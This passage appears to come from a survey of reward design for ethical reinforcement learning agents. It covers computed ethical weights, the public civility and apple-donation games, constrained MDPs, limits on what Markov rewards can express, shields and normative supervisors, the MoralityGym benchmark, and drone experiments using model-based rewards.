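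The guarantee covers the agent's final policy, not what it does while learning. It also assumes that the agent finds the best policy. Tabular Q-learning does so under the conditions that Watkins and Dayan set out, which is why Rodríguez Soto restricts the thesis to tabular methods.

The computed weight also depends on the agent's discount factor, γ. At γ = 0.9, emptying the pond is unattractive even without a penalty, so any weight above 0.5 is enough. But if an agent with γ = 0.4 entered a pond with a weight of 0.51, its return would be 2.49 from emptying the pond and only 1.67 from sharing. Rodríguez Soto presents the approach as robust to agents whose preferences the designer cannot control. In the pond example, the smallest weight is robust in this way only if the designer knows how much the agents discount the future. A designer who did not know could use a weight of 2, which makes sharing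 the best policy at every discount factor above 0 but imposes heavier penalties than most agents need.

The most important limit is that the theorem guarantees conformity only to the ethical reward as written. In the pond example, the agent could also share the pond and then steal fish from the neighbour's basket. The ethical reward does not penalise theft, so this policy has an ethical value of 0, the highest possible, and it brings in more fish than honest sharing. It is therefore the ethical-optimal policy by definition, and the theorem guarantees that a successful learner will steal. Raising the weight on the ethical reward would not help, because the ethical reward for theft is 0 at any weight.

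The procedure also requires the designer to know how every action changes the environment, and computing the hull already gives the designer the policy that the agent is supposed to learn. If the designer controlled the agent too, it would be simpler to install that policy directly. The method makes more sense where other people supply the agents, as in a fishery or power grid open to many users.

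### The public civility game

The standard test case is the public civility game. *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) introduced it before the weight calculation existed. Two agents cross a small grid to their destinations, and a piece of garbage may block the way. An agent can push it aside, which may hit the other agent, or push it all the way to a bin. Each agent receives a reward of 20 for arriving and −1 for every step before that, and loses a further 3 if the garbage hits it.

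With only these rewards, an agent expects a higher reward from being uncivil, whatever the other agent does. Against a civil partner, it expects 6.38 if it is uncivil and 5.30 if it is civil. Against an uncivil partner, it expects 5.45 if it is uncivil and 4.37 if it is civil. The game differs from the prisoner's dilemma in that two uncivil agents do better (5.45 each) than two civil agents (5.30 each). The only case for mutual civility is therefore the moral value of not hurting others and keeping the street clean.

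Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the moral rewards by hand, at −10 for throwing garbage at the other agent and 10 for putting it in the bin. They chose these values so that an agent's worst outcome from being civil would be better than its best outcome from being uncivil. Both agents learned with tabular Q-learning, and the researchers repeated the training and testing 300 times for each set of rewards.

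| Rewards | Average steps to the goal | Episodes in which an agent was hurt | Episodes ending with garbage in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own goal only | 3.68 | 63% | 13% |
| With the penalty for throwing | 4.05 | 0% | 45% |
| With the penalty and the reward for the bin | 4.08 | 0% | 100% |

The penalty alone ended the violence, and the agents took about 10 per cent longer to arrive. Adding the reward for using the bin produced complete civility and lengthened the journey by less than a further 1 per cent. Once the moral rewards were in place, neither agent could gain by abandoning civility, even though both were learning at once.

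The thesis then calculates values instead of setting them by hand, in a version where only the left agent learns and the other follows a fixed program. In one calculation, with ethical rewards of 10 and −10 and a discount factor of 0.7, three policies lie on the hull.

| Policy | Individual value | Ethical value | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage away regardless | 4.67 | −10 | Below 0.24 |
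| Avoid hitting the other agent, but ignore the bin | 2.27 | 0 | Between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Take the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

The individual values match arrivals on the fourth, fifth and sixth steps, so behaving civilly delays the agent by two steps. The formula gives the last threshold as (2.27 − 0.59)/(2.4 − 0) = 0.7. At w = 0.5, the agent would obey the norm but leave the street dirty.

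With the weight set to 0.71, a Q-learner learned to take the garbage to the bin. Its values settled at 0.59 and 2.4, exactly as the calculation predicted, in fewer than 1,500 episodes. In another version, with ethical rewards of 1 and −1, Rodríguez Soto reports that the weight has to exceed 7. The weight is meaningful only relative to the scale of the ethical reward, and in both versions putting the garbage in the bin must bring more than 7 points in total.

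A minimal weight leaves little room for error. At a weight of 0.71, the civil policy is worth 2.29 and the policy that ignores the bin is worth 2.27. A Q-table that converges can separate values this close, but a learner that only approximates them might not. The theorem allows a larger weight, which would widen the gap.

### Several learners in one environment

When several agents learn, what is best for one depends on the others. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues extend the method by asking for an *ethical equilibrium*, in which every agent puts the shared ethical aim first and pursues its own aim only as far as that allows. If all agents but one keep their policies fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. The procedure therefore breaks the game into one problem per agent, first to find the ethical equilibrium and then to find a weight that makes each agent's part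 in it worth learning. Each agent can then learn from a single reward.

The extension focuses on settings where the ethical aim can be met even if only some of the agents act. For example, a single passer-by can save a person drowning in a pond, and in CleanUp a few agents can keep the river clean for everyone. A fishery is different because one fisher can empty it, however carefully the others behave.

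Suppose two learners share the pond, with no chase and γ still at 0.4, and any agent that tries to take everything receives an ethical reward of −1, weighted by w. If the neighbour shares, an agent prefers sharing once w exceeds 4/3. If the neighbour tries to take everything, sharing brings nothing and joining in brings 1.5 − w, so an agent prefers sharing only if w exceeds 1.5. At w = 1.4, sharing and stripping the pond together are therefore both equilibria. Two learners that begin by trying to take everything may continue to do so, even though w passes the single-agent test.

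Above 1.5, sharing is best whatever the neighbour does. Game theorists call such a policy dominant, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues adapt the concept to Markov games because agents can find dominant policies independently. Not every environment has dominant policies. In *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) write that the method makes strict assumptions, including that each agent has an optimal behaviour regardless of what the others do and that all agents can see the whole environment. They consider both assumptions unlikely to hold in large, realistic settings.

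The test case was an ethical version of an apple-gathering game. Agents need enough apples to survive, but some gather them more efficiently than others. A donation box lets agents give away surplus apples or take apples they need. The ethical aim is beneficence, meaning help for those who would otherwise not survive. With the computed weight, independent Q-learners learned when to donate and when to take, and this offset the inequality enough for everyone to survive. The trial had only two agents on a 3-by-4 grid.

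### Approximate versions for larger environments

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues moved the same game to a 16-by-32 grid with five agents, two of them efficient. Each agent sees only a 9-by-9 area and needs 15 apples to survive. It loses a point for every step until it has 15, gains a point for each apple and loses a point for each donation. The ethical reward is 0.7 when an agent donates while it has enough to survive and −1 when it takes from the box without needing to.

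A table would be impractical at this size, so each agent trained its own neural networks with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. The procedure became one of estimation:

1. Train the agents with a very large weight, here 10, and treat their behaviour as the ethical reference.
2. Train them again with a weight of 0.
3. For each agent, find the weight at which the two behaviours would be worth the same to it, and take the largest of these weights plus a small margin.
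4. Train the agents with that weight. If they do not match the reference, repeat the comparison with a higher weight.

One efficient agent, for example, had an individual return of −165 and an ethical return of 15.3 in the reference run, compared with −125 and −0.3 in the run without ethics. The agent's total return is the same in both runs when the ethical return has a weight of about 2.5. The researchers set the weight to 2.6, and the agents matched the reference on the first attempt.

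| Result | Weight 0 | Weight 2.6 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which all five agents survive | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Runs that end with a full donation box | 0% | 95% | 96% |
| Individual returns of the two efficient agents | −93 and −125 | −125 and −138 | −138 and −165 |
| Individual returns of the three inefficient agents | About −499 each | −262 to −324 | −265 to −335 |

At a weight of 2.6, the efficient agents gave up 32 and 13 points, while each inefficient agent gained at least 176. In 1,000 test runs, no agent took apples from the box without needing them. The researchers wanted the smallest sufficient weight partly because, as the last two columns show, the efficient agents lost more at a weight of 10 without saving anyone else. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues add that moral rewards may cost money to pay out, and that very large ones can destabilise the training of neural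 networks.

These are good results, but they are no longer backed by a proof. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues state that, to their understanding, no deep reinforcement learning algorithm preserves the guarantees of the original method, and that their environment may not produce perfectly ethical agents. The networks also learned the reference behaviour, so they could have missed a more beneficent policy at a weight of 10. The later test would not have revealed this, because it only checks whether agents do as well as the reference.

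In *Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues searched for the weight differently. They obtained the reference by training agents with a lexicographic algorithm, which improves the individual return only where this does not reduce the ethical return. They then repeatedly halved a range of weights, starting with 0 to 10. In each round, they trained agents with the weight at the midpoint and checked whether the group's total ethical return came within 4 points of the reference. If it did, they kept the lower half of the range, and otherwise the upper half. After six rounds, the range was less than 0.2 wide.

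The researchers did this for two populations of five agents, one with two efficient agents and the other with four, and found weights of 2.5 and 1.72 respectively. In the resulting environments, agents that learned independently all survived in 100 and 98 per cent of runs, compared with 10 and 66 per cent when the ethical reward had no weight. Halving relies on every weight above some threshold working and every weight below it failing, a pattern that noisy training can upset. It also requires a full training run for each halving, and the researchers put the total at 420 million training steps.

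The test of total ethical return can miss poor outcomes for individual agents. In the population with a single inefficient agent, that agent nearly always survived, but its average individual return was −18.1 in the finished environment, compared with −7.9 under the reference policy. The total did not reflect this difference because the ethical reward counts donations, and the efficient agents donated slightly more than before.

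None of these gathering experiments tests whether agents spare a resource. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues note that the original game was about depletion, which they call a different problem from theirs. Their agents learned to help those who could not feed themselves, much as the RAWL·E agents did by throwing berries. The weight calculation can in principle account for damage to the stock, as it does at the pond, but these researchers tested it on other problems. Besides the garbage and the donation boxes, Rodríguez Soto applied it to a conversational agent, which learned to conduct surveys respectfully.

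### Changing who receives what

A designer can also change the incentives without adding a moral reward, by changing how the harvest is divided. Suppose a planner at the pond collects every fish and gives each fisher half. Sharing still gives the agent a reward of 1 per step. Driving the neighbour off now gives only 0.5, because the agent gets one of the two fish and still loses 0.5 for the chase. Emptying the pond gives a single reward of 1.5, which is less than the discounted total of 1.67 from sharing at γ = 0.4. The even split makes sharing the best policy for any discount factor above 1/3.

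Checking whether ethical behaviour is optimal is easy in a pond with three policies, but much harder when many users draw on several connected resources. A planner proposed in 2026 for networks of common pools learns how to allocate the resource instead of computing a weight for a moral reward. There is no proof for it comparable to the one for ethical weights, so a designer would have to test experimentally whether its users learn restraint.

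## The view that some limits must be kept apart from the reward

Splitting the catch evenly or penalising the agent for chasing changes what it gains by doing wrong, but it will still do wrong if it can gain enough. Some researchers think this is a poor way to treat a prohibition. In their view, the agent should not weigh a forbidden act against fish at all, however much it could gain.

### The case against fixed penalties

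In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make this case for machine learning in general. They criticise the habit of adding each requirement to the training objective with a fixed weight. They accept this for preferences that may give way to other aims, but think it is often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements.

One of their complaints is that, in practice, a suitable weight for a penalty is hard to find. The weight sets a rate of exchange between reward and violations, but a designer usually has a specific limit in mind. The designer can't write "no more than one chase in ten steps" into a penalty, and so has to guess a weight, train the agent, check the result and guess again. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and finding a suitable weight took seven full training runs. A method that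 used the limit directly needed one. If the designer has a model of the environment, calculating a sufficient weight removes some of this guesswork.

They also complain that putting limits in the reward weakens accountability. If a fishery limits the catch to two fish per step, anyone can check whether the agents comply, and raising the limit to three is a visible decision that people can contest. Lowering a penalty weight from 1.4 to 1.3 may relax the requirement just as much, but it looks like routine tuning.

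### A limit that no fixed penalty can express

The usual model for a separate limit is the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the chances of moving between states, and a reward. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with an upper limit. With a single cost, the agent looks for the policy π that

maximises R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

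where R(π) is the long-run reward from following π, C(π) is the long-run cost and d is the limit. Both can be discounted sums or averages per step. A policy that breaks the limit is out of the running, however high its reward. At the pond, the cost could be 1 for each chase and 1 for emptying the pond. With a limit of zero, sharing is the only one of the three policies left, whatever the discount factor, and nobody has to calculate a weight.

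A small example shows where a fixed penalty fails. An agent can choose an act that gives a reward of 2 and does 1 unit of harm, or one that gives a reward of 1 and does no harm. Average harm may not exceed 0.5 per step. The best policy chooses each act half the time, which gives an average reward of 1.5 per step and does exactly the permitted amount of harm. A fixed penalty would replace this limit by subtracting w from the reward for each unit of harm.

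| Share of steps with the harmful act | Reward | Harm | Score at w = 0.9 | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** | **1** |
| Half | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.05 | **1** | 0.95 |
| All | 2 | 1 | **1.1** | **1** | 0.9 |

The agent always does the harmful act when the weight is below 1 and never does it when the weight is above 1. In the second case, it gives up reward that the limit would have allowed. At exactly 1, every mixture has the same score, so the agent has no reason to prefer the right one to constant harm. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same pattern for a problem with one continuous variable, where the solution also jumps from one extreme to the other as the weight passes 1. A further problem is that ordinary Q-learning picks the action with the highest Q-value, so it does not deliberately mix two actions in the same state.

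Defenders of penalties can rightly reply that if the limit is zero harm, any weight above 1 works. At w = 1.01, the harmful act is worth 0.99 and the harmless one 1, so the agent never does harm. The example therefore counts against using penalties to express quotas, but not bans.

A penalty may be able to enforce even a quota if the agent has some memory. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated costs to the state and shows that, with a large enough penalty for exceeding the limit, every optimal policy respects it. The example needs only a simpler memory, a record in the state of whether the previous act was harmful. The designer then penalises a harmful act only if it directly follows another. With a penalty above 1, the agent alternates between the two acts, which gives the ideal averages of 1.5 and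 0.5. Ramirez and colleagues exempt from their criticism penalties that apply only to violations of a limit. But the designer now has to find a suitable memory as well as a suitable penalty.

### Adjusting the weight during learning

A designer can also state the limit and let the learning process find the weight. In the common version, the agent trains for a round under the current weight, and the algorithm then updates it:

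w ← max(0, w + η(h − d))

Here h is the average harm in the last round, d is the limit and η is a step size. The weight rises when harm is above the limit and falls when it is below.

In the mixing example, suppose η is 0.3 and the weight starts at 0. At first the agent always chooses the harmful act, so the weight rises by 0.15 a round and reaches 1.05 after seven rounds. The agent then switches to the harmless act, which lowers the weight to 0.90, so the agent switches back. From then on it alternates between the two acts, and its average harm approaches 0.5.

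Although the limit holds over the whole sequence of policies, no single policy in it is the right one. If the designer stops training at any point and installs the current policy, the agent will either always do harm or never do it. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is a general problem. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible at a point between them. It can do so by choosing at random between the two moves open to it in each place, but no fixed weighting of the rewards teaches it this policy. To solve this, they treat the weights as part of the state. The agent learns how to act under any weights, and the algorithm keeps updating them after training ends. They prove that the agent then satisfies every limit in the long run and earns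 close to the best possible reward.

The proof requires that some policy stay below each limit by a margin. No policy can do less than zero harm, so the proof does not cover an outright ban. The update still works in the simple example. With d = 0, the weight can only rise, and after four harmful rounds it reaches 1.2 and the agent stops doing harm. The method finds a sufficient weight without a model of the environment, but only after the agent has done harm in all four rounds.

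### What a single reward can express

The mixing example is one case of a more general question theorists have asked, which is what a *Markov reward* can express. This is the standard kind of reward in Q-learning, and it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state.

Two of the researchers who made the early case for learning ethics from rewards also worked on *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). The paper considers tasks given as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind, it proves that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. One such task requires an agent on a grid to always move in the same direction, whichever direction it chooses.

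In a similar case, an agent visits two ponds in turn and must fish exactly one, but it may choose which. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, then fishing and not fishing must be equally good choices at each pond, so fishing both ponds or neither is also optimal. The designer can avoid this problem by rewarding the agent for fishing the first pond and sparing the second, which leaves a single best policy. The agent then behaves acceptably but loses a choice that the rule allowed.

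Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or determine that none exists. When they drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, nearly every setting they tried produced some sets that no reward could express, so the failures are not limited to contrived examples. They also prove that even when a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

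Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a stricter test, which requires the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. They prove that a Markov reward combining several objectives can pass this test only if the combination is equivalent to a weighted sum. Except in degenerate cases, this rules out using maximin, maximising a reward subject to a limit, or ranking the objectives so that one always comes first.

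No finite penalty weight can reproduce a strict ranking in which avoiding harm always comes first. Suppose the mixing example also has a third act, idling, which gives no reward and does no harm. An agent that always idles averages 0 reward per step. Another agent does the harmful act once in 100 steps and the harmless rewarded act otherwise, so it averages 1.01 reward and 0.01 harm per step. The strict ranking puts the idle agent first, but a penalty does so only if its weight exceeds 101. If the other agent does harm once in 1,000 steps, the weight has to exceed 1,001, and rarer harm requires a still larger weight.

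How much this matters depends on what the designer needs. With any weight above 1, the best policy still never does harm and always earns 1. Skalse and Abate accept that a reward can make any single policy optimal if that policy always takes the same action in the same state. But they argue that learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward should also rank the imperfect policies they do find. This is a fair point about large problems, though people may disagree about whether the idle agent is better than one that keeps earning but does harm once in 1,000 steps.

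Their most relevant result for shared resources concerns what an agent could still do, not just what it does. Their example is a requirement that an agent always be *able* to return to its starting state, even if it never does. At the pond, this would mean that the fish can always recover. In any one environment, a designer can express this requirement with an ordinary reward by working out which states are beyond recovery and penalising them. But no single reward expresses it in every environment. A penalty for removing all three fish protects the original pond, but it would not prevent an agent from removing two, which would be fatal in a pond that can replace only one fish per step.

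Rule languages also have gaps. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares rewards with linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time, such as "the pond is never empty". Each can express some orderings of policies that the other can't. In an environment without randomness, a formula in this logic only sorts fixed policies into those that satisfy it and those that don't, so it can't rank three policies from best to worst. This works for a prohibition, but not for a preference for more fish over fewer.

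### Ranked objectives in Q-learning

An agent can follow a strict ranking if it never adds the objectives together. In the simplest form of ranked Q-learning, it keeps one table of Q-values for the moral reward and another for fish. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It looks up the moral Q-values for the current state and keeps only the actions with the highest value, or those within a small tolerance of it.
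2. Among these, it picks the action with the highest Q-value for fish.
3. It updates each table with the matching reward. For the next state, it considers only the actions that step 1 would keep there.

In the pond example, suppose the moral reward is −1 for a chase and −1 for emptying the pond. The moral Q-values then settle at 0 for sharing and −1 for each of the other actions. Step 1 rules out everything except sharing, so the agent shares at every discount factor. The designer has to decide that both acts are wrong, but doesn't have to set a value in fish for either one.

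Learned values are rarely exact. Without the tolerance, an estimate of −0.001 instead of 0 would rule out a harmless action, however many fish it brought. With a tolerance of 0.05, the agent ignores such errors, but this brings back a little of the trade-off, because the agent may also accept an action with a 5 per cent chance of harm if it brings more fish, and may do so at every step.

### Shields and supervisors

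Ranked Q-learning still has to try harmful actions to learn that they are harmful. A *shield*, which Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described for reinforcement learning in 2018, checks each action before the agent carries it out. The designer writes the limit in temporal logic and supplies a simplified model of how actions affect the environment. Software uses both to work out which actions could make a later breach unavoidable. The shield can either remove those actions from the agent's options or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. The agent learns from rewards as usual within the remaining options.

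The normative supervisor that Neufeld and colleagues introduced in 2021 can handle more complicated norms. It uses defeasible deontic logic, a formal system for obligations, permissions and prohibitions in which an exception can override a general rule. For instance, a rule against taking two fish might not apply when the neighbour has offered its share. At each step, the supervisor translates the situation into facts, and a theorem prover determines which actions comply with the norms. The agent then picks the compliant action with the highest Q-value. If no action complies, the supervisor selects the least serious violation.

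Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on a "vegan" version of Pac-Man, where the agent must not eat ghosts even though eating them scores points. Because the supervisor is separate from the learned values, a designer can change the norms without retraining the agent. However, checking only the current action can let the agent reach a position where every available action breaks a norm. A shield avoids this by looking ahead, but it needs a model that predicts the consequences correctly.

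### Why irreversible damage favours blocking

The argument for blocking is strongest when a single mistake is permanent. Suppose an agent at the pond has already learned to prefer sharing but still explores, choosing at random among its three actions on 5 per cent of steps. The chance that it empties the pond on any given step is 0.05/3, or 1 in 60. The chance that it does so within 60 steps is

1 − (59/60)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.64

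The chance that the agent empties the pond within 300 steps is over 99 per cent. With two such learners, the chance is 64 per cent within 30 steps. A larger penalty does not help, since random exploration ignores Q-values. Exploring less only postpones the loss. A single agent that explores 0.5 per cent of the time still has about a 64 per cent chance of emptying the pond within 600 steps. A designer could reduce exploration quickly enough to give the pond a real chance of surviving for ever, but the agent would then not get the endless trials that the convergence theorem requires.

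A limit in a constrained Markov decision process does not solve this problem by itself, because it applies to the policy the agent ends up with. A changing weight does not solve it either, because it responds only after harm has occurred. A shield that blocks emptying the pond reduces the chance of that action to zero from the first step, provided the shield's model is right. The agent can still explore the other two actions indefinitely, and the convergence theorem applies to this smaller decision problem.

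The case for keeping a limit apart from the reward is weaker when the damage is temporary. The same agent accidentally chases its neighbour away about once in 60 steps, but the neighbour returns at the next step, and a designer might accept that in exchange for an agent that learns from experience.

### Ranked norms in MoralityGym

In *MoralityGym*, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested learners against ranked norms. Their benchmark contains 98 small grid environments based on the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The agent has to reach a goal while trolleys run towards people, animals or robots. It can pull levers to divert a trolley or push a bystander onto the track.

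The researchers score each norm from 0 to 1 and combine the scores into a morality metric, a weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. Each higher norm has a weight 100 times as large as one plus the sum of all the weights below it, so with two norms the weights are 200 and 1. In one scenario, five people die if the agent does nothing, three die if it flips a switch, and one dies if it pushes a bystander. The metric gives these scores:

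| Agent's choice | Deaths | Avoiding personal harm ranks first | Minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Under the ranking that puts personal harm first, letting five people die instead of three makes almost no difference to an agent's score. A score close to 1 therefore shows little about how well the agent follows the lower norms. The metric is also a weighted sum, which cannot reproduce a strict ranking exactly. It approximates one by ignoring very small differences in the higher norm, which makes the weights grow quickly. With seven norms, the longest ranking in the experiments, the highest norm has a weight of about 2 trillion.

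Rosen and colleagues compared five agents. One acted at random. Three used PPO, the policy-gradient method from the apple-gathering experiments. Of these, one had only the task reward, one had a fixed penalty of 50 times the moral cost, and one adjusted the penalty during training to meet a limit. The fifth agent used constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which restricts each update to a small change that should keep the cost within its limit. The researchers report scores for 14 combinations of ranking and scenario, based on three training runs each.

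| Agent | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 0.91 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Random | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| PPO with an adjustable penalty | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| PPO with the task reward only | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.52 |

The fixed penalty came first in all 14 combinations, and the adjustable penalty did worse than random behaviour in 13. Rosen and colleagues conclude that existing safe-learning methods often fail in such dilemmas. But their results also show that a well-chosen penalty can beat methods designed to respect limits, which is a problem for the view that limits must be kept apart from the reward.

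The comparison has weaknesses, though. The researchers set the cost limit at zero, which no policy can meet in a scenario like the one above, where somebody dies whatever the agent does. The constrained methods also used a different software library and different training settings from the fixed-penalty agent. Random behaviour scored 0.96 in one combination, which suggests an agent can sometimes score well just by failing to act. None of the agents used a shield or ranked Q-tables. Rosen and colleagues remark that ranked learning has seen little practical use, although it seems the natural choice for a benchmark built on rankings.

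These environments have no shared stock, so the results are more relevant to conflicts between norms than to exclusion or resource damage. A strict ranking also cannot represent a dilemma between norms of equal force, as Rosen and colleagues acknowledge.

### Who writes the limits

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, object that designers must encode principles in advance, which makes systems that rely on such limits brittle in ambiguous or new situations. They add that an agent may comply with a rule without acquiring any lasting disposition to behave well. They would still keep a hard filter for the few non-negotiable constraints and let learned policies handle everything else. Their design is a conceptual framework, which they have not tested. Experience with constraints in machine ethics is also limited. Vishwanath and colleagues class only three of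 the papers they reviewed as constrained or safe reinforcement learning, compared with 13 that use several objectives.

Blocking particular acts also leaves the same gap as penalising them. An agent blocked from emptying the pond or chasing the neighbour may still steal from the neighbour's basket.

The designer could limit outcomes instead, for example by requiring that the neighbour keep at least one fish per step. That covers the chase, the theft and any other action that reduces the neighbour's catch, including those nobody foresaw. But unless the designer can predict which actions will break the limit, the agent has to find out by breaking it, so the limit may not prevent the first offence. Blocking an action can prevent the first offence, but only if somebody foresaw it.

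In a shared environment, a shield must also account for what the other agents might do. The agent can safely take one fish as long as its neighbour takes no more than one. If the neighbour might take two, the shield has to stop the agent from fishing. If the neighbour might take all three, no restriction on the agent alone can protect the fish, so the limit has to apply to both agents.

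## Whether a moral reward is itself a hand-coded rule

A shield is openly a hand-coded rule. Designers who instead deduct points for chasing the neighbour claim to do something different, since the agent can still chase and has to learn for itself that sharing is better. Critics answer that the penalty is the same rule written as a number. Part of the dispute is over the phrase "without hand-coded rules", which can mean that nothing blocks the forbidden act, that the reward contains no moral term, or that no designer wrote the moral content. A design that uses a penalty fits only the first meaning.

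### The objection

A designer who wants to penalise a wrong has to specify it, decide how the program will detect it and choose the size of the penalty. Tennant and colleagues, for instance, encoded a familiar moral rule by deducting 5 points from their duty-based agent whenever it defected against a partner that had just cooperated.

Choosing the size of a penalty is a moral judgement too. Rigley and colleagues cite research on self-driving cars in which the penalty for a collision ranged from −10 to −1,000. Some of that spread may only reflect different scales, because a penalty's effect depends on its size relative to the other rewards. But somebody still had to decide how much delay was acceptable to avoid a crash.

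The difference between a penalty and a rule also shrinks as the penalty grows. Rodríguez Soto's method sets the moral weight just high enough that breaking a norm is never the best choice. An agent that learns perfectly under that weight behaves as if somebody were enforcing the norm.

Even specialists find it hard to separate moral rewards from hand-coded rules. Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed work published before January 2024, giving the number of relevant papers as 62 in one place and 48 in another. Most of the papers did not state an ethical theory, so the reviewers assigned one. They called a paper deontological if its researchers had coded norms and then trained an agent to maximise a reward based on them. If they found no explicit coding of rules or norms, they called it consequentialist, meaning based on outcomes. They listed 12 papers as deontological and 11 as consequentialist.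 Four papers by one team used the public civility game, and the reviewers put two in each group.

### The reply

Defenders of moral rewards answer that a rule prescribes conduct, whereas a reward defines what matters and the agent learns how to act. The difference appears in situations the designer did not foresee.

Suppose a rare drought leaves only two fish in the pond. The neighbour takes one as usual, and the pond refills only if the agent leaves the other. One agent follows two enforced rules, never to chase the neighbour and never to take three fish, but neither applies here. At γ = 0.4, taking the last fish is worth 1 and leaving it is worth 0.4 × 1.67 = 0.67, so this agent takes it and the pond does not refill. A second agent has no rules but loses 1.6 whenever it empties the pond and 0.6 whenever it chases the neighbour. Taking the last fish is now worth 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so this agent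 leaves it, even though its designer never thought about droughts.

The example is a little unfair to rules, because a designer could also have written "never leave the pond empty". The second agent did better because its designer described an outcome instead of an act. Still, whoever enforces such a rule has to predict which actions lead to the outcome, whereas a Q-learner can learn this from experience, though probably only by taking the last fish at least once. The reply also covers only new ways of causing a harm the designer has already named, so theft from the neighbour's basket, for instance, still goes unpenalised.

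### Testing how much the numbers matter

If a reward only specifies what matters, moderate changes to its numbers should not change the agent's behaviour much. Experiments by Rigley and colleagues partly test this. They used tabular Q-learning to train a simulated drone in three settings, each with five grids of 20 by 20 cells. A programmer wrote five reward functions for each setting, running the agent and adjusting the numbers between attempts. The researchers compared these with a single reward computed from a specialist model. Testing six rewards on each of the 15 grids took 90 runs.

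| Setting | Hand-set reward | Reward from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping aid after a disaster | 10 to 100 for each badly hit cell, 0 to 100 for arriving, −1 for other cells | Predicted deaths × people affected × damage costs |
| Crossing a game reserve | −10 or −50 for scaring animals away, 10 to 100 for arriving, −1 or 0 for other cells | Minus the disturbance to predator and prey numbers |
| Delivering a defibrillator | −1 or −10 for delays, or −1 for every cell, and 0 or 50 for arriving | The patient's expected chance of survival |

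The drone also received 50 for arriving under each of the modelled rewards. In the game reserve, the model was a version of the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how the numbers of prey, x, and predators, y, change over time:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K) − axy

dy/dt = βxy − Dy

Prey multiply at rate r until they approach K, the number the land can support, and predators eat them at a rate set by a. Predators multiply when they eat, at a rate set by β, and die at rate D. For each cell, the researchers compared the model's result for undisturbed animals with its result after the drone had scared some away, and subtracted the difference from the reward. They based the animals' reactions on field data on how mammals respond to drones.

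For the defibrillator, the chance of survival after t minutes was 0.549 × t^(−0.584), which is 55 per cent after one minute, 37 per cent after two and 14 per cent after ten. The second minute of delay lowers the chance by 18 percentage points, and the tenth by less than one. A flat penalty per step does not reflect this difference.

### Where the model helped

The model did best in the game reserve. The drone trained on it did not change wildlife numbers or predator–prey dynamics on any of the five grids. The drones with hand-set rewards disturbed significantly more wildlife, even though all of those rewards penalised scaring animals.

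The programmer's first attempt suggests how this could happen. It gave −10 for scaring animals, 100 for arriving and 0 for other cells, with γ = 0.9. Suppose a cell with animals lies directly between the drone and its destination. Flying through is worth −10 + 0.9 × 100 = 80. Going around takes two more steps and is worth 0.9³ × 100 = 72.9, so the drone flies through. With −50 for the animals and 10 for arriving, the combination that worked best overall, flying through is worth −41 and going around is worth 7.3, so the drone goes around. Both sets of rewards penalise scaring animals, but the drone avoids them only under the second.

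The model's advantage was smaller in the disaster setting. The drone trained on the model relieved more total damage than the average for hand-set rewards on four of the five grids, and more damage per cell on three. The best hand-set reward beat the model on some grids. With the defibrillator, the model did better than the hand-set average but only equalled the best hand-set reward. A deduction of 1 for every cell was enough there, because the task was only to find a short route.

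These comparisons somewhat favour the model. The researchers scored the drones on predicted damage, wildlife disturbance and expected survival, which are the same as, or close to, the quantities the modelled rewards optimise. The change in wildlife numbers is the fairest measure, since the hand-set rewards penalised it directly and still did worse. The average of all five hand-set rewards is also a weak baseline, because a designer who had tuned a reward five times would keep the best version. Rigley and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on a single programmer. In the defibrillator setting, the two kinds of agent also had different discount factors and learning rates, which may explain part of the gap.

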